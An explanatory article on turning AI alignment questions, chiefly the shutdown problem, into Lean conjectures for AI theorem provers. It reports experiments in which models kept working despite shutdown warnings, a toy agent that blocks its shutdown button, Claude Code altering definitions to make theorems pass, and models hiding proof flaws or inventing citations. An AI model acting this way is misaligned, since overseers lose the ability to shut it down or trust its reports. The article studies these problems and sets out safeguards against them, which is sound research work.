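# Turning AI alignment questions into formal conjectures for AI theorem provers

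## What does it mean to turn an alignment question into a formal conjecture?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend them to pursue. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. Much alignment research is experimental. Researchers put a model into a test situation and record what it does. A smaller group works with definitions and theorems, as mathematicians do. Because AI systems can now prove hard theorems, people could write a question down exactly and leave the proof to a machine. A formal conjecture is a mathematical statement with every term defined that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

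AI developers would like it to be true that a capable agent will not resist being switched off. It may not be, because an agent with almost any goal gets further if it keeps running. In *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, Elliott Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Experiments on whether AI models resist shutdown have given mixed results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses the most comprehensive one, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) managed to keep answering between 88% and 95% of the time. A plain instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3,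 but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the prompt explained how to shut down. The results therefore depend on the prompt's wording, and none of these models could have done serious harm by staying on. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of this and related behaviour in systems up to mid-2025. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible" and found no study whose setting was realistic enough to give high confidence about deployed systems.

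Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, argued in an interview with Will Petillo that nobody can reliably extrapolate from experiments without a theory, because a trend may hold for every system tested so far and break on the next one. Kosoy also considers theory unusually feasible here, since algorithms are mathematical objects that theorists can study before anyone builds them. Kosoy grants that theory alone doesn't supply facts about the world. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more cautious. It thinks experiments on current models may be too weak to establish safety and full formal verification may be too hard, so it looks for proofs that cover part of the argument and evidence for the rest.

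### Four words to define

Mathematicians cannot use the switch-off claim as it stands because "agent", "capable", "resist" and "switched off" lack mathematical definitions. Such a definition replaces a word with a condition that any given object either meets or fails.

Kosoy informally describes an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of its world and uses them to make long-term plans. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper that posed the shutdown problem, defines an agent much more simply, as whatever picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that scores outcomes. (Other models, such as the off-switch game, make the agent unsure what its operators want.) Under the *Corrigibility* definition, the obvious reading of "capable" is that no available action would have scored higher. This standard is very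 demanding, and no real system meets it across the board.

"Resist" is harder to define. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems after the warning. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as not resisting if it steers itself to a shutdown state. The paper acknowledges that this lets an agent stall, or pressure the people making the decision, so long as it shuts down later. A stricter definition by Carey and Everitt closes that loophole. Researchers also disagree about what good behaviour would be. Thornley wants an agent that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its shutdown button. Thorstad drops the ban on causing it, because an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe perhaps ought to invite a shutdown.

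Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers can specify what "switched off" means, and admit in a footnote that this is unrealistic. It is unrealistic because, as one reader of Thornley's paper pointed out, an agent may have already set up other agents that carry on when it stops.

### A toy statement

Giving each word its simplest definition produces an example small enough to work through. Suppose the operators have just asked the agent to switch off. Let A be a finite set of actions, one of which is *off*. For each action a in A, let the whole number w(a) be its utility for the agent's task. An agent is capable if it picks an action that maximizes w(a), and it resists if it picks any action other than *off*.

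A first attempt at a conjecture might be "If *off* has higher utility than every other action, then a capable agent picks *off*." This is true but useless. "Capable" means picking the action with the highest utility, so the conclusion (the part after "then") only restates the hypothesis (the part after "if"). The conjecture assumes that *off* has the highest utility, when the worry was whether it would.

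Published theorems can draw a milder form of the same complaint. Thornley's First Theorem is, roughly, that agents who prefer their shutdown button to remain unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed. One commenter on *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems* felt that this added little to the informal reasoning. Thornley replied that the detail helps guide the search for solutions, and that work on the later theorems had suggested one. The later theorems also matter more to his argument, since by the Second, agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such preferences.

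A better toy statement lets the designers penalize disobedience by subtracting a number k from the utility of every action except *off*. The conjecture is that *there is a k such that, for every task w, a capable agent picks* off. The quantifiers "there is" and "for every" fix how much the statement covers. This conjecture is worth checking because it could be false, and in fact it is false. Suppose the agent has two actions, *off* and *work*. For any k the designers choose, there is a task with w(*off*) = 0 and w(*work*) = k + 1. After the penalty, *work* still scores 1, which is more than 0, so the agent keeps working. This is a counterexample, a case in which the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails, and one is enough to refute the conjecture.

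Swapping the two quantifiers changes the answer. The new version, the tailored fine, is that *for every task w, there is a k such that a capable agent picks* off. To prove it, let M be the highest utility of any action, which exists because A is finite, and let k = M − w(*off*) + 1. Any action other than *off* had utility at most M, so after the fine it scores at most w(*off*) − 1. This is less than *off* scores, so a capable agent picks *off*. For example, if *off* is worth 0 and the best work is worth 10, a fine of 11 is enough.

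A proof is a series of steps like these, each following from the definitions, the hypotheses or earlier steps. This one covers infinitely many tasks, which no amount of testing could do. It also shows that the designers must know how much the agent stands to gain by disobeying before they can set the fine.

The word "finite" matters because if there are infinitely many actions with ever higher utility, no action is best, so no agent counts as capable. The sentence "every capable agent picks *off*" is then vacuously true, meaning it holds because there are no capable agents.

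### What Lean checks

A proof assistant is software in which definitions, statements and proofs are all code, and which checks the proofs mechanically. Lean is the one most used for AI-written mathematics. Its main library, mathlib, held 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions in July 2026, by the count in the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, so an author can take finite sets and whole numbers off the shelf. The tailored fine looks like this:

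```lean
import Mathlib

variable {A : Type} [Fintype A] [DecidableEq A]

def fined (w : A → ℤ) (off : A) (k : ℤ) (b : A) : ℤ :=
  if b = off then w b else w b - k

def Capable (u : A → ℤ) (a : A) : Prop :=
  ∀ b : A, u b ≤ u a

theorem tailored_fine (off : A) (w : A → ℤ) :
    ∃ k : ℤ, ∀ a : A, Capable (fined w off k) a → a = off := by
  sorry
```

In the Lean code, A is a finite collection of actions (`Fintype`), and `DecidableEq` is bookkeeping that lets Lean test whether two actions are the same. The fined utility of an action b is w(b) if b is *off*, and w(b) − k otherwise. An action a is a capable choice under the utility u if no action has higher utility than a. The theorem is that for any action *off* and any task w, there is a whole number k such that every capable choice under the fined utility is *off*.

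The arrow in `A → ℤ` marks a function from actions to integers, while the arrow in the last line of the statement means "implies". LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains the overlap by treating a theorem as a function that takes the hypotheses as inputs and returns an output whose type is the conclusion.

The word `sorry` is a placeholder for the proof. Lean accepts it with a warning and records that the theorem now depends on a special axiom (a statement taken without proof) which, according to Lean's *Axioms* page, "can be used to prove anything". Lean would also accept `sorry` in place of a proof of the universal fine, which is false. So when Lean accepts a file that ends in `sorry`, we know that the statement is well-formed code but not whether it is true, which makes `sorry` a convenient way to write down a conjecture. The command `#print axioms` lists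 every axiom a theorem relies on, directly or through earlier results, so it also reveals when a theorem depends on a `sorry` in an earlier lemma.

When somebody replaces the `sorry` with a real proof, Lean turns it into a fully spelled-out object called a proof term and passes that to the kernel, a small program that, according to Lean's reference manual, "does nothing other than check proof terms". People trust the kernel because it is small. The software that found the proof can be large and unreliable, since the kernel should reject a bad proof term whatever produced it.

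This makes the arrangement attractive for AI, which can do two separate jobs. The first is autoformalization, which means translating informal mathematics into proof-assistant code like the lines above. The second is proving, where an AI takes a statement and searches for a proof, or for a disproof such as the *work* counterexample. In Lean, the model proposes a step, Lean returns either what remains to be proved or an error message, and the model proposes another. A mistake by the prover wastes time but does little other harm. A mistake in the translation is worse, because the kernel checks the proof against the formal statement but can't check whether the statement matches what its author meant.

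Lean's guidance on validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones. For both, it recommends writing the statement in a trusted "challenge" file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and using a separate tool to confirm that the submitted solution proves exactly that statement.

### From the worry to a real system

The whole route has five links, and the toy example passes through all of them.

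1. The worry: a capable agent may resist being switched off.
2. The definitions: a finite set of actions, a utility for each, "capable" as picking the highest, "resist" as picking anything but *off*.
3. The statement: for every task there is a large enough fine.
4. The proof: set the fine one higher than the most the agent could gain.
5. The claim about a real system: developers can make an AI system accept shutdown by penalizing disobedience heavily enough.

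The machine checks that the proof establishes the statement. People are responsible for everything else in the list, and in this case the claim about a real system does not follow.

One fault comes from the definition of "resist", which covers only what the agent does after the request arrives. Soares and colleagues added an earlier step, at which the agent can interfere with the button. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 if it leaves the button alone and nobody presses it, and 9 if it spends some effort on blocking the button for good. If the agent doesn't interfere, the operators press the button half the time, and the agent then shuts down and receives some reward c. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 + c/2 on average, and blocking it is worth 9, so the agent blocks the button whenever c is below 8. This can happen even if the penalty for disobedience is enormous, because the agent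 would obey a request but prevents one from arriving. Their first theorem generalizes this calculation by showing that the agent prefers to interfere when c is below some threshold. Raising c doesn't easily solve the problem, because their second theorem shows that too high a reward gives the agent a reason to get its own button pressed.

The tailored fine remains a theorem through all of this. It would remain one if *off* were called *launch*, since its proof works for any action the designers single out and names don't affect the kernel's check. The same caution applies to more ambitious work. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a Lean proof of the expected-utility theorem, a classic result about when a utility function can represent an agent's preferences. It also includes a structure named `safetyConstraint` and describes it as turning safety from a qualitative goal into a quantifiable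 property. That may be true within the formal system, but applying it to an actual AI system requires a modelling assumption that the objects in the code correspond to real actions and catastrophes. Support for that assumption has to come from outside Lean.

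## Who proposes this, and what can AI provers do today?

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean, had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Vanessa Kosoy concluded that work on AI provers could be a good way to reduce the risk from AI, because strong provers would speed up agent foundations, the search for mathematical theories of agents, and might decide whether that search succeeds. Kosoy also liked that more capable AI systems, though harder to control, can prove more theorems for the people trying to control them.

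Much of the work in agent foundations is a search for the right definitions, and Kosoy didn't claim that the field consists of stated problems that only need proofs. Proving things is one step in a loop of proposing and revising definitions. The toy example went through this loop once, when the counterexample to the universal fine led to the tailored one. A theorist with a fast prover could do so many times in a day.

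### Preparing the questions

In December 2024 a forum writer made the case more urgently. The writer argued that AI abilities improve at different speeds, and that proving theorems in Lean should improve early because the checker marks every attempt right or wrong, which is an ideal training signal. For a while AI would be superb at solving problems but still poor at planning long projects, and the scarce skill would be asking good questions. The writer gave theorists two to three months to prepare. In that time they should agree on formal definitions in every field that alignment theory touches, without spending time on formal proofs of known theorems. Each researcher should also write a bank of 100 to 1,000 questions, to avoid losing a week or two deciding what to ask when a strong prover appeared. The writer insisted on machine-checked proofs because the models of the time tended to hide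 or play down the flaws in proofs they couldn't finish.

In a forum thread called "wingspan's Shortform", OhadA similarly concluded that alignment researchers should work on turning philosophical ideas into mathematics rather than on hard proofs. The researchers would make the ideas precise and then write them in Lean. For example, someone might find a formal definition of an aligned agent, give it to an AI system and get back fifty pages of Lean constructing such an agent. OhadA would not let the system write the definition, because if people have only a rough idea of what they want, an adversarial system could offer a definition that sounds right but has a hidden flaw. OhadA also pointed out that such a system could prove anything if Lean or its axioms were inconsistent.

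Donald Hobson proposed a scheme in which the prover would, in effect, search for ideas as well as proofs. People type in definitions, starting from the standard axioms of set theory, and a model trains itself by trying to prove or disprove random statements built from those definitions. People can define computer programs in the same way. They then ask the system for short programs that solve a toy problem and that it can prove many short theorems about. Filters remove theorems that hold for trivial programs, or that are so easy that a copy of the model a tenth of the size can prove them.

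In another scheme, Hobson assumes that many alignment problems have mathematical solutions that are simple in the way expected utility maximization is, and that an expert could recognize one within a few days. Hobson suggested scoring a theorem by how often it helps to settle random statements, then looking for simple structures with many short, high-scoring theorems. Hobson noted that "1 = 2" would score extremely well, because anything can be proved by assuming it, so the score needs some protection against such statements.

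OhadA's warning applies fairly strongly here because the machine proposes the structures. Hobson thought the risk was small for a model trained only on mathematics, since it would have had little chance to learn how to manipulate people. That reasoning doesn't apply to most of today's provers, which are general language models trained on human writing. Hobson worried more that the search might find a simple recipe for a dangerous AI, and wanted its output to go to people who wouldn't rush to run it.

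In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects automation to go best where people can judge the work by experiments or formal methods. Mathematicians, like experimental scientists, have strong and long-established ways of telling whether a result is right. Philosophy has much weaker ones, and so does the part of alignment research that Carlsmith calls conceptual, where people can do little to test an idea except think about it. Choosing a definition of "aligned agent" looks like conceptual work, so Carlsmith's argument supports handing over the proofs to AI far more than the definitions. Carlsmith also worries about AI systems that secretly sabotage the research they are asked to do. A proof assistant helps with that because its kernel checks proofs without relying on the prover's honesty, but it can't reveal that an AI found a proof and withheld it.

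### Would better provers speed up AI in general?

Kosoy granted that provers might help people build more capable AI, but thought the effect would be weak because new theorems haven't been the main source of progress in AI. A reader replied that the danger came from the research rather than the theorems, since techniques for training a model to prove things could also produce general models that reason better. DeepMind was already testing an Olympiad system built on Gemini, its general model.

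Kosoy was defending a hypothetical safety-conscious project, not DeepMind's. The argument was that such a project could keep its techniques secret, protect its systems and offer access only to selected people. The reader doubted that anyone outside a large company could afford the computing power, and thought the ideas would probably spread within one. There was also some evidence that training on mathematics and code, where a machine can check the answers, made models better at broader tasks.

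The strongest provers of late 2026 are the big companies' own general models, or software that calls them, so the doubters were right that proving would be hard to separate from general ability. This makes it hard to argue for building a new prover on safety grounds. But the objection is much weaker for a theorist who only wants to use a prover, because the companies have already built these systems, and asking one of them for a proof about shutdown does little to make the next model more capable.

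### How the forecast fared

Two to three months was much too short. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, in Quanta Magazine, shows how far off strong provers still were. From January to late May 2025, Terence Tao and three other mathematicians tried a DeepMind system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36. AlphaEvolve writes programs that search for mathematical objects, which is useful but a long way from writing difficult proofs in Lean. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six Olympiad problems. That October Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimization method. ChatGPT kept giving incorrect proofs, and Ryu had to pick out the correct parts and feed them back. Solving a simplified version of the question this way took him about twelve hours over three days.

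The first large-scale attempt to settle open problems in Lean came in May 2026. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that an AI agent had settled 9 of 353 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. A much simpler agent, which alternated between writing Lean and reading Lean's output, solved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. The provers the forum writer had in mind arrived about a year and a half after the post, so theorists had far longer to prepare than the post allowed for.

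### Tests on research problems

The First Proof project tests AI on problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. It began with an informal round in February 2026. Entrants ran their own systems and solved over half of ten problems, with varying amounts of human help. In the June and October rounds, the organizers ran the systems with a 24-hour limit and no human input, and about thirty experts graded the anonymized answers. The table gives the results that First Proof (2026) reported for three kinds of system.

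| Round | System | Correct, out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil | 7 | about $3,200 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 |
| October 2026 | Humanize | 0 | about $2,000 |

ProofCouncil is a harness, software that calls AI models many times and checks their work. An academic team built it, but it runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). Humanize runs on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download. Each round used new problems, so some of the improvement may be luck in which problems were selected, though the drop in cost is hard to explain that way. For now, a theorist who wants a strong prover has to pay a large company to use one.

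These proofs were in ordinary mathematical prose, and the June referees' reports describe two gaps that Lean would have exposed, which shows why the forum writer insisted on it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems tended to work through routine steps in great detail and hurry past the difficult ones. On a geometry problem set by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem that was essentially the answer, attributed it to one of Guth's own papers and deduced the result from it. On a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere, meaning everywhere outside a negligible set. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that gap, and the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to spot it.

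Another reason to want machine checking is the expert time that grading takes. GPT-6 Astra wrote its ten October answers for $36, but thirty specialists had to meet for two days to grade all fifty answers from that round.

AI models solve few of the hardest problems in controlled Lean tests. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tests models on 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, chosen for interest and difficulty from a list of 652. Each model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the four other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom built the test partly in response to Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance.

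### The announced results

Those complaints apply to some of the year's best-known results, although the results are real. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found using the model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. If a map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from those formulas, is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map doesn't fold or crush space around any point. According to the conjecture, some polynomial map must then undo it. As Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains, Alpöge's map in three dimensions has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends several points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. This refutes the conjecture in every dimension above two. The formula fits in a social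 media post, and mathematicians could check it easily without Lean.

On 1 August OpenAI released ten proofs. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI, 2026) describes each as solving, or making substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem, in fields that include coding theory, group theory and quantum complexity. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, noted that none of the problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade, that each proof cost less than $2,000, and that OpenAI supplied Lean versions. OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried at similar cost without success.

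OpenAI was more open about failures in October, when it released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the model had attempted (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and *On mass-produced math* puts the cost of that very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Most results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

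A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the October results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, none of which had a Lean version, and repaired fourteen others. The collection is strong in theoretical computer science, probably the field closest to Kosoy's idea of studying agents as algorithms. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in that field, including one on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately.

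If the model did as well on a theorist's 1,000 questions as on OpenAI's 4,000, it would make progress on roughly 90 of them. One pass through the 1,000 questions would cost $300,000 at Adamczewski and Bloom's budget, or $3,600 at GPT-6 Astra's cost per First Proof problem. The estimate of 90 could be too low or too high. Few people have worked on most alignment questions, so more of them might be solved quickly. But new questions are also more likely to contain mistakes, and a quick proof may only mean that the definitions already contained the conclusion, as they did in the first attempt at the toy conjecture.

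### November 2026

The largest result so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude and released on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes the unusual release, which consisted of a four-page note and a huge body of Lean code, with no paper.

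The Lean community certified the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Volunteers copied it into a separate file, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound, which answers much of OhadA's worry about inconsistencies in Lean.

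The proof has taken longer to understand than to check. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that all 175,187 files compile and rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein is also writing an account for human readers, but the 265-page draft of 22 November still reduced the argument to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. This matters for alignment because theorists often want to learn more from a proof than that a statement is true. Thornley's work on the shutdown theorems suggested a solution, and a proof that nobody can yet follow is less likely to do so.

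On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how fast computers can multiply large matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, and by 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, but OpenAI's answer is exactly 9/4. The company had published the faster method in October, and several mathematicians have since proved in their own ways that the exponent can be as low as 9/4. The November paper adds an argument that no method can do better, and OpenAI has formalized the resulting exponent in Lean.

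The Lean version follows the challenge-file format that Lean recommends for AI-written proofs. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) compares this version with the paper. Lean has checked the exponent only for programs that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper's theorem also allows division. This difference is small, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems, but a reader who saw only "verified in Lean" would not know about it. Lean also hasn't checked the exact bound that the paper gives for matrices of each size.

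Anthropic followed at the end of the month with four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These too come with Lean proofs, and Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points to an accompanying list of places where the Lean version differs from the papers. The main result is a new quantum attack on some of these methods. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers judged that using the attack against the current US standards would take vastly more computation than using known attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The panel expects the attack to improve but does not yet know whether it will become a practical threat. Other results in the papers strengthen the case for a different type of lattice system.

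### Problems that came ready-made

All of these problems were precisely stated before the AI started to prove anything. The Jacobian conjecture had existed in its general form since 1939. Number theorists had studied the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and somebody had already put it into mathlib. Erdős left his questions as short mathematical statements. Even the new attack that the AI found in the lattice papers is on problems that cryptographers had already defined.

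Formulating a problem can be much of the work, as some of the First Proof problems show. Sucharit Sarkar contributed one about a space built from curves that join matching letters in a word. Sarkar explained that the novelty lay in the definition of the space, and that its properties are fairly easy to work out once people understand what the definition represents. The AI systems received that definition as part of the question. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving things, and wrote in June 2026 that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do it.

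There are hints that it sometimes can. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve for pairs of card shufflings that scored highly on a measure of complexity. When they studied the program it produced, they noticed that the program built high-dimensional cubes, a structure nobody had asked for and specialists had missed for fifty years. This is close to what Hobson hoped for, although the mathematicians had to recognize the cubes themselves and had given AlphaEvolve an exact quantity to maximize.

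The people checking Alpöge's proof could compare it with a statement already in mathlib. An alignment theorist who wants a machine to prove something about aligned agents usually has to write the formal statement first.

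## How can a machine-checked proof be a proof of the wrong statement?

The kernel can certify a proof but not statement fidelity, which is how closely the formal statement matches what its author meant. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, list four requirements for a good formalization: Lean must accept the code, the proof must have no gaps such as `sorry`, the formal theorem must state exactly what the informal one does, and the formal proof must follow the original reasoning. Lean can certify the first two. The other two require comparing code with ordinary language, so they need a human or AI judge.

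A theorist who only wants to know whether a conjecture is true can usually ignore the last requirement, because any proof will do, but can't ignore fidelity. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof. One reason is that people tend to stop looking for mistakes once they hear a machine has checked the result.

### How statements go wrong

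The tailored fine shows how small a mistake can be. In its Lean code, an action `a` is capable if every action `b` satisfies `u b ≤ u a`. If someone changes `≤` to `<`, a capable action must have more utility than every action, including itself, so no action is capable. The theorem that every capable choice is *off* then becomes vacuously true, and Lean accepts a proof that uses a fine of zero.

Another small change would make the true statement false. The code measures utility in integers, written `ℤ`, which can be negative. If it used `ℕ`, the whole numbers from zero upwards, Lean's subtraction would stop at zero, so 2 − 3 would equal 0. With *off* worth 0 and *work* worth 10, no fine could then push *work* below *off*. This kind of mistake is easier to catch than one that makes a statement trivially true, because a good prover will refute the false statement and somebody will ask why,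 while a proof of the trivial one looks like a success.

A prover that can edit the whole file has a reason to make the first kind of change. In a 2026 funding proposal on the site Manifund, a mathematician who wants to formalize AI safety research reports seeing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, occasionally change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. If the agent's task is to make Lean accept the file, it may change a definition to do that without intending to deceive anyone.

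A proof can be correct without answering the intended question, as with Erdős problems 124 and 477. Public records of AI results list the proofs for both as partial or variant results rather than full solutions.

Problem 124 is about whether every large enough number is a sum of powers of several given bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, using each power of each base at most once. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1, as they do here (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6). In one version, 1 counts as a power of every base, since d⁰ = 1. A harder version leaves out the 1s and requires that the bases have no common factor.

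The easier version has a short proof, which lists the powers in increasing order. Let N be the next power to be listed. For each base d, the powers already listed add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵉ is the first power of d not yet listed and so is at least N. Over all the bases, these sums total at least N − 1. If sums of the earlier powers reach every number up to that total, then including N extends the range without leaving a gap, and the same step works for each later power. Without the 1s, each base's sum falls by 1 and the argument fails. A Lean proof of the easier version is valid, but that version lacks the condition that made the problem hard.

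In Problem 477, a wrong quantifier can change the question. The problem takes a polynomial f of degree at least two and asks for a set A of whole numbers such that every whole number can be written in exactly one way as a + f(n), with a in A and n positive. The harder question is whether *any* polynomial has such a set. If someone writes instead that *every* polynomial has one, a single counterexample refutes the statement. Take f(n) = n² − n + 1, for which f(n + 1) − f(n) = 2n. If two members of A differ by 2n, the larger plus f(n) equals the smaller plus f(n + 1), so some number has two representations. A can therefore contain at most one even number and one odd number. Since f is never negative, numbers below the smallest member of A then have no representation.

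People make such mistakes often, even when they write the statements by hand for others to use. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He et al., 2026) reports error counts for two collections of formal statements used to test AI systems. Other researchers corrected 118 of the 371 statements in ProofNet (31.8%), and users have found at least 58 errors among the 672 statements in PutnamBench (8.6%). These are mostly textbook exercises and competition problems, whose meaning nobody disputes, so an alignment theorist formalizing "deception" for the first time should expect to make more errors.

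### Safeguards

The Manifund proposal sets out a procedure for catching these errors. For each result, a person first writes a short article in ordinary mathematical language. The article contains only the definitions and the theorem or conjecture, and notes any differences from the original source. The same person then writes a Lean target file that follows the article closely and serves as the challenge file that Lean recommends. AI systems mostly write the proofs, in a separate solution file.

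The proposer wants to write the target file without AI help because no robust tool checks statements the way the kernel checks proofs. If an AI writes both the statement and the proof, formal verification gives less protection against an untrustworthy prover. The proposer adds that having a person write the statement and an AI write the proof is worthwhile when the statement is short compared with its proof. Miranda's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof of hundreds of pages, but a conjecture in alignment may need pages of new definitions.

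The target file also contains sanity-check lemmas, which are simple facts that should hold if the definitions are right. For the toy example, a useful one is that some action is always capable:

```lean
theorem some_capable (off : A) (u : A → ℤ) :
    ∃ a : A, Capable u a := by
  sorry
```

This is true of the original definition, because a finite set of whole numbers has a largest member. It is false once `<` replaces `≤`, so a prover could easily refute it. It is also useful to check that a plainly incapable choice fails the definition and that the hypotheses of the main theorem can all hold at once. Each of these lemmas rules out one possible error, but they can't establish that a definition is right.

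The next safeguard is to list the axioms a proof depends on. Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) point out in *SorryDB* that a file that builds may still have holes, because `sorry` is valid Lean and other constructs can have a similar effect. An author can also use the keyword `axiom` to assume anything. The command `#print axioms` exposes both, if somebody runs it and recognizes which axioms are standard.

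Finally, the proposal uses a program called Comparator to compare the two files and check that the solution proves the theorems in the target. SafeVerify does the same job. Either tool should catch a prover that swaps `≤` for `<`, because the definition in the solution would no longer match the target's. A mistake that was already in the target would pass both tools, so finding it depends on how well people read Lean. The proposer would like to test how well people spot malicious formalizations, with and without AI help.

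A researcher who doesn't know Lean can't follow this procedure. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, offers a looser one for research on economics and computation, in which an AI writes the statements as well as the proofs. Garg thinks formalization errors are most common in translating the statements, so the workflow puts each paper's definitions and theorems in one compact file, even if the proofs run to more than a hundred thousand lines. An AI judge checks that each statement in the paper has an accurate Lean counterpart, and a dashboard lets people record which translations they have checked themselves.

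Garg's set of 20 fully formalized papers shows that this works at some scale. Each paper used about a week's quota on a $200-a-month AI subscription. But the human checker still has to be able to read Lean, and people have not validated much of the shared library, so a theorem in the compact file can look right and still depend on a wrong library definition.

### How well can machines judge fidelity?

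If AI could reliably judge whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning, theorists could skip most of this work. Current systems are getting better at writing faithful statements but still get many wrong. Jana and colleagues cite ShadowBench, a test on which the best agent produced Lean code that compiled for 61.8% of research-level statements but matched the intended meaning for only 11.2%. This is partly because developers train many of these models only on whether Lean accepts the proof, so a proof of the wrong theorem gets the same reward as a proof of the right one.

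AIProver's reward also depends on whether the formal statement is faithful to the original. AIProver consists of an open-weight model and the software that runs it, and other agents can use it as an add-on. Jana and colleagues gave each system four attempts at translating and proving research-level theorems, and counted a success if at least one attempt got the meaning right.

| System | Without AIProver | With AIProver |
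|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | 34.1% | 62.4% |

On its own, AIProver reached 36.7%, up from 15.7% for the model it started from. But for about one theorem in five, none of the best combination's four attempts was faithful, and for the rest a user still has to work out which attempt is faithful.

Judging a formal statement is easier when a trusted formal version already exists, because a program can compare the two Lean statements. Asking a prover to show that each implies the other is too weak a test, because any two provable statements pass it. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational", which are unrelated but both proved in Lean's library. A stronger prover makes the problem worse, because it can prove more unrelated statements outright. When the researchers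 asked a language model only for proofs that compile, it "proved" the equivalence of about two in five non-equivalent pairs under two of the four prompts.

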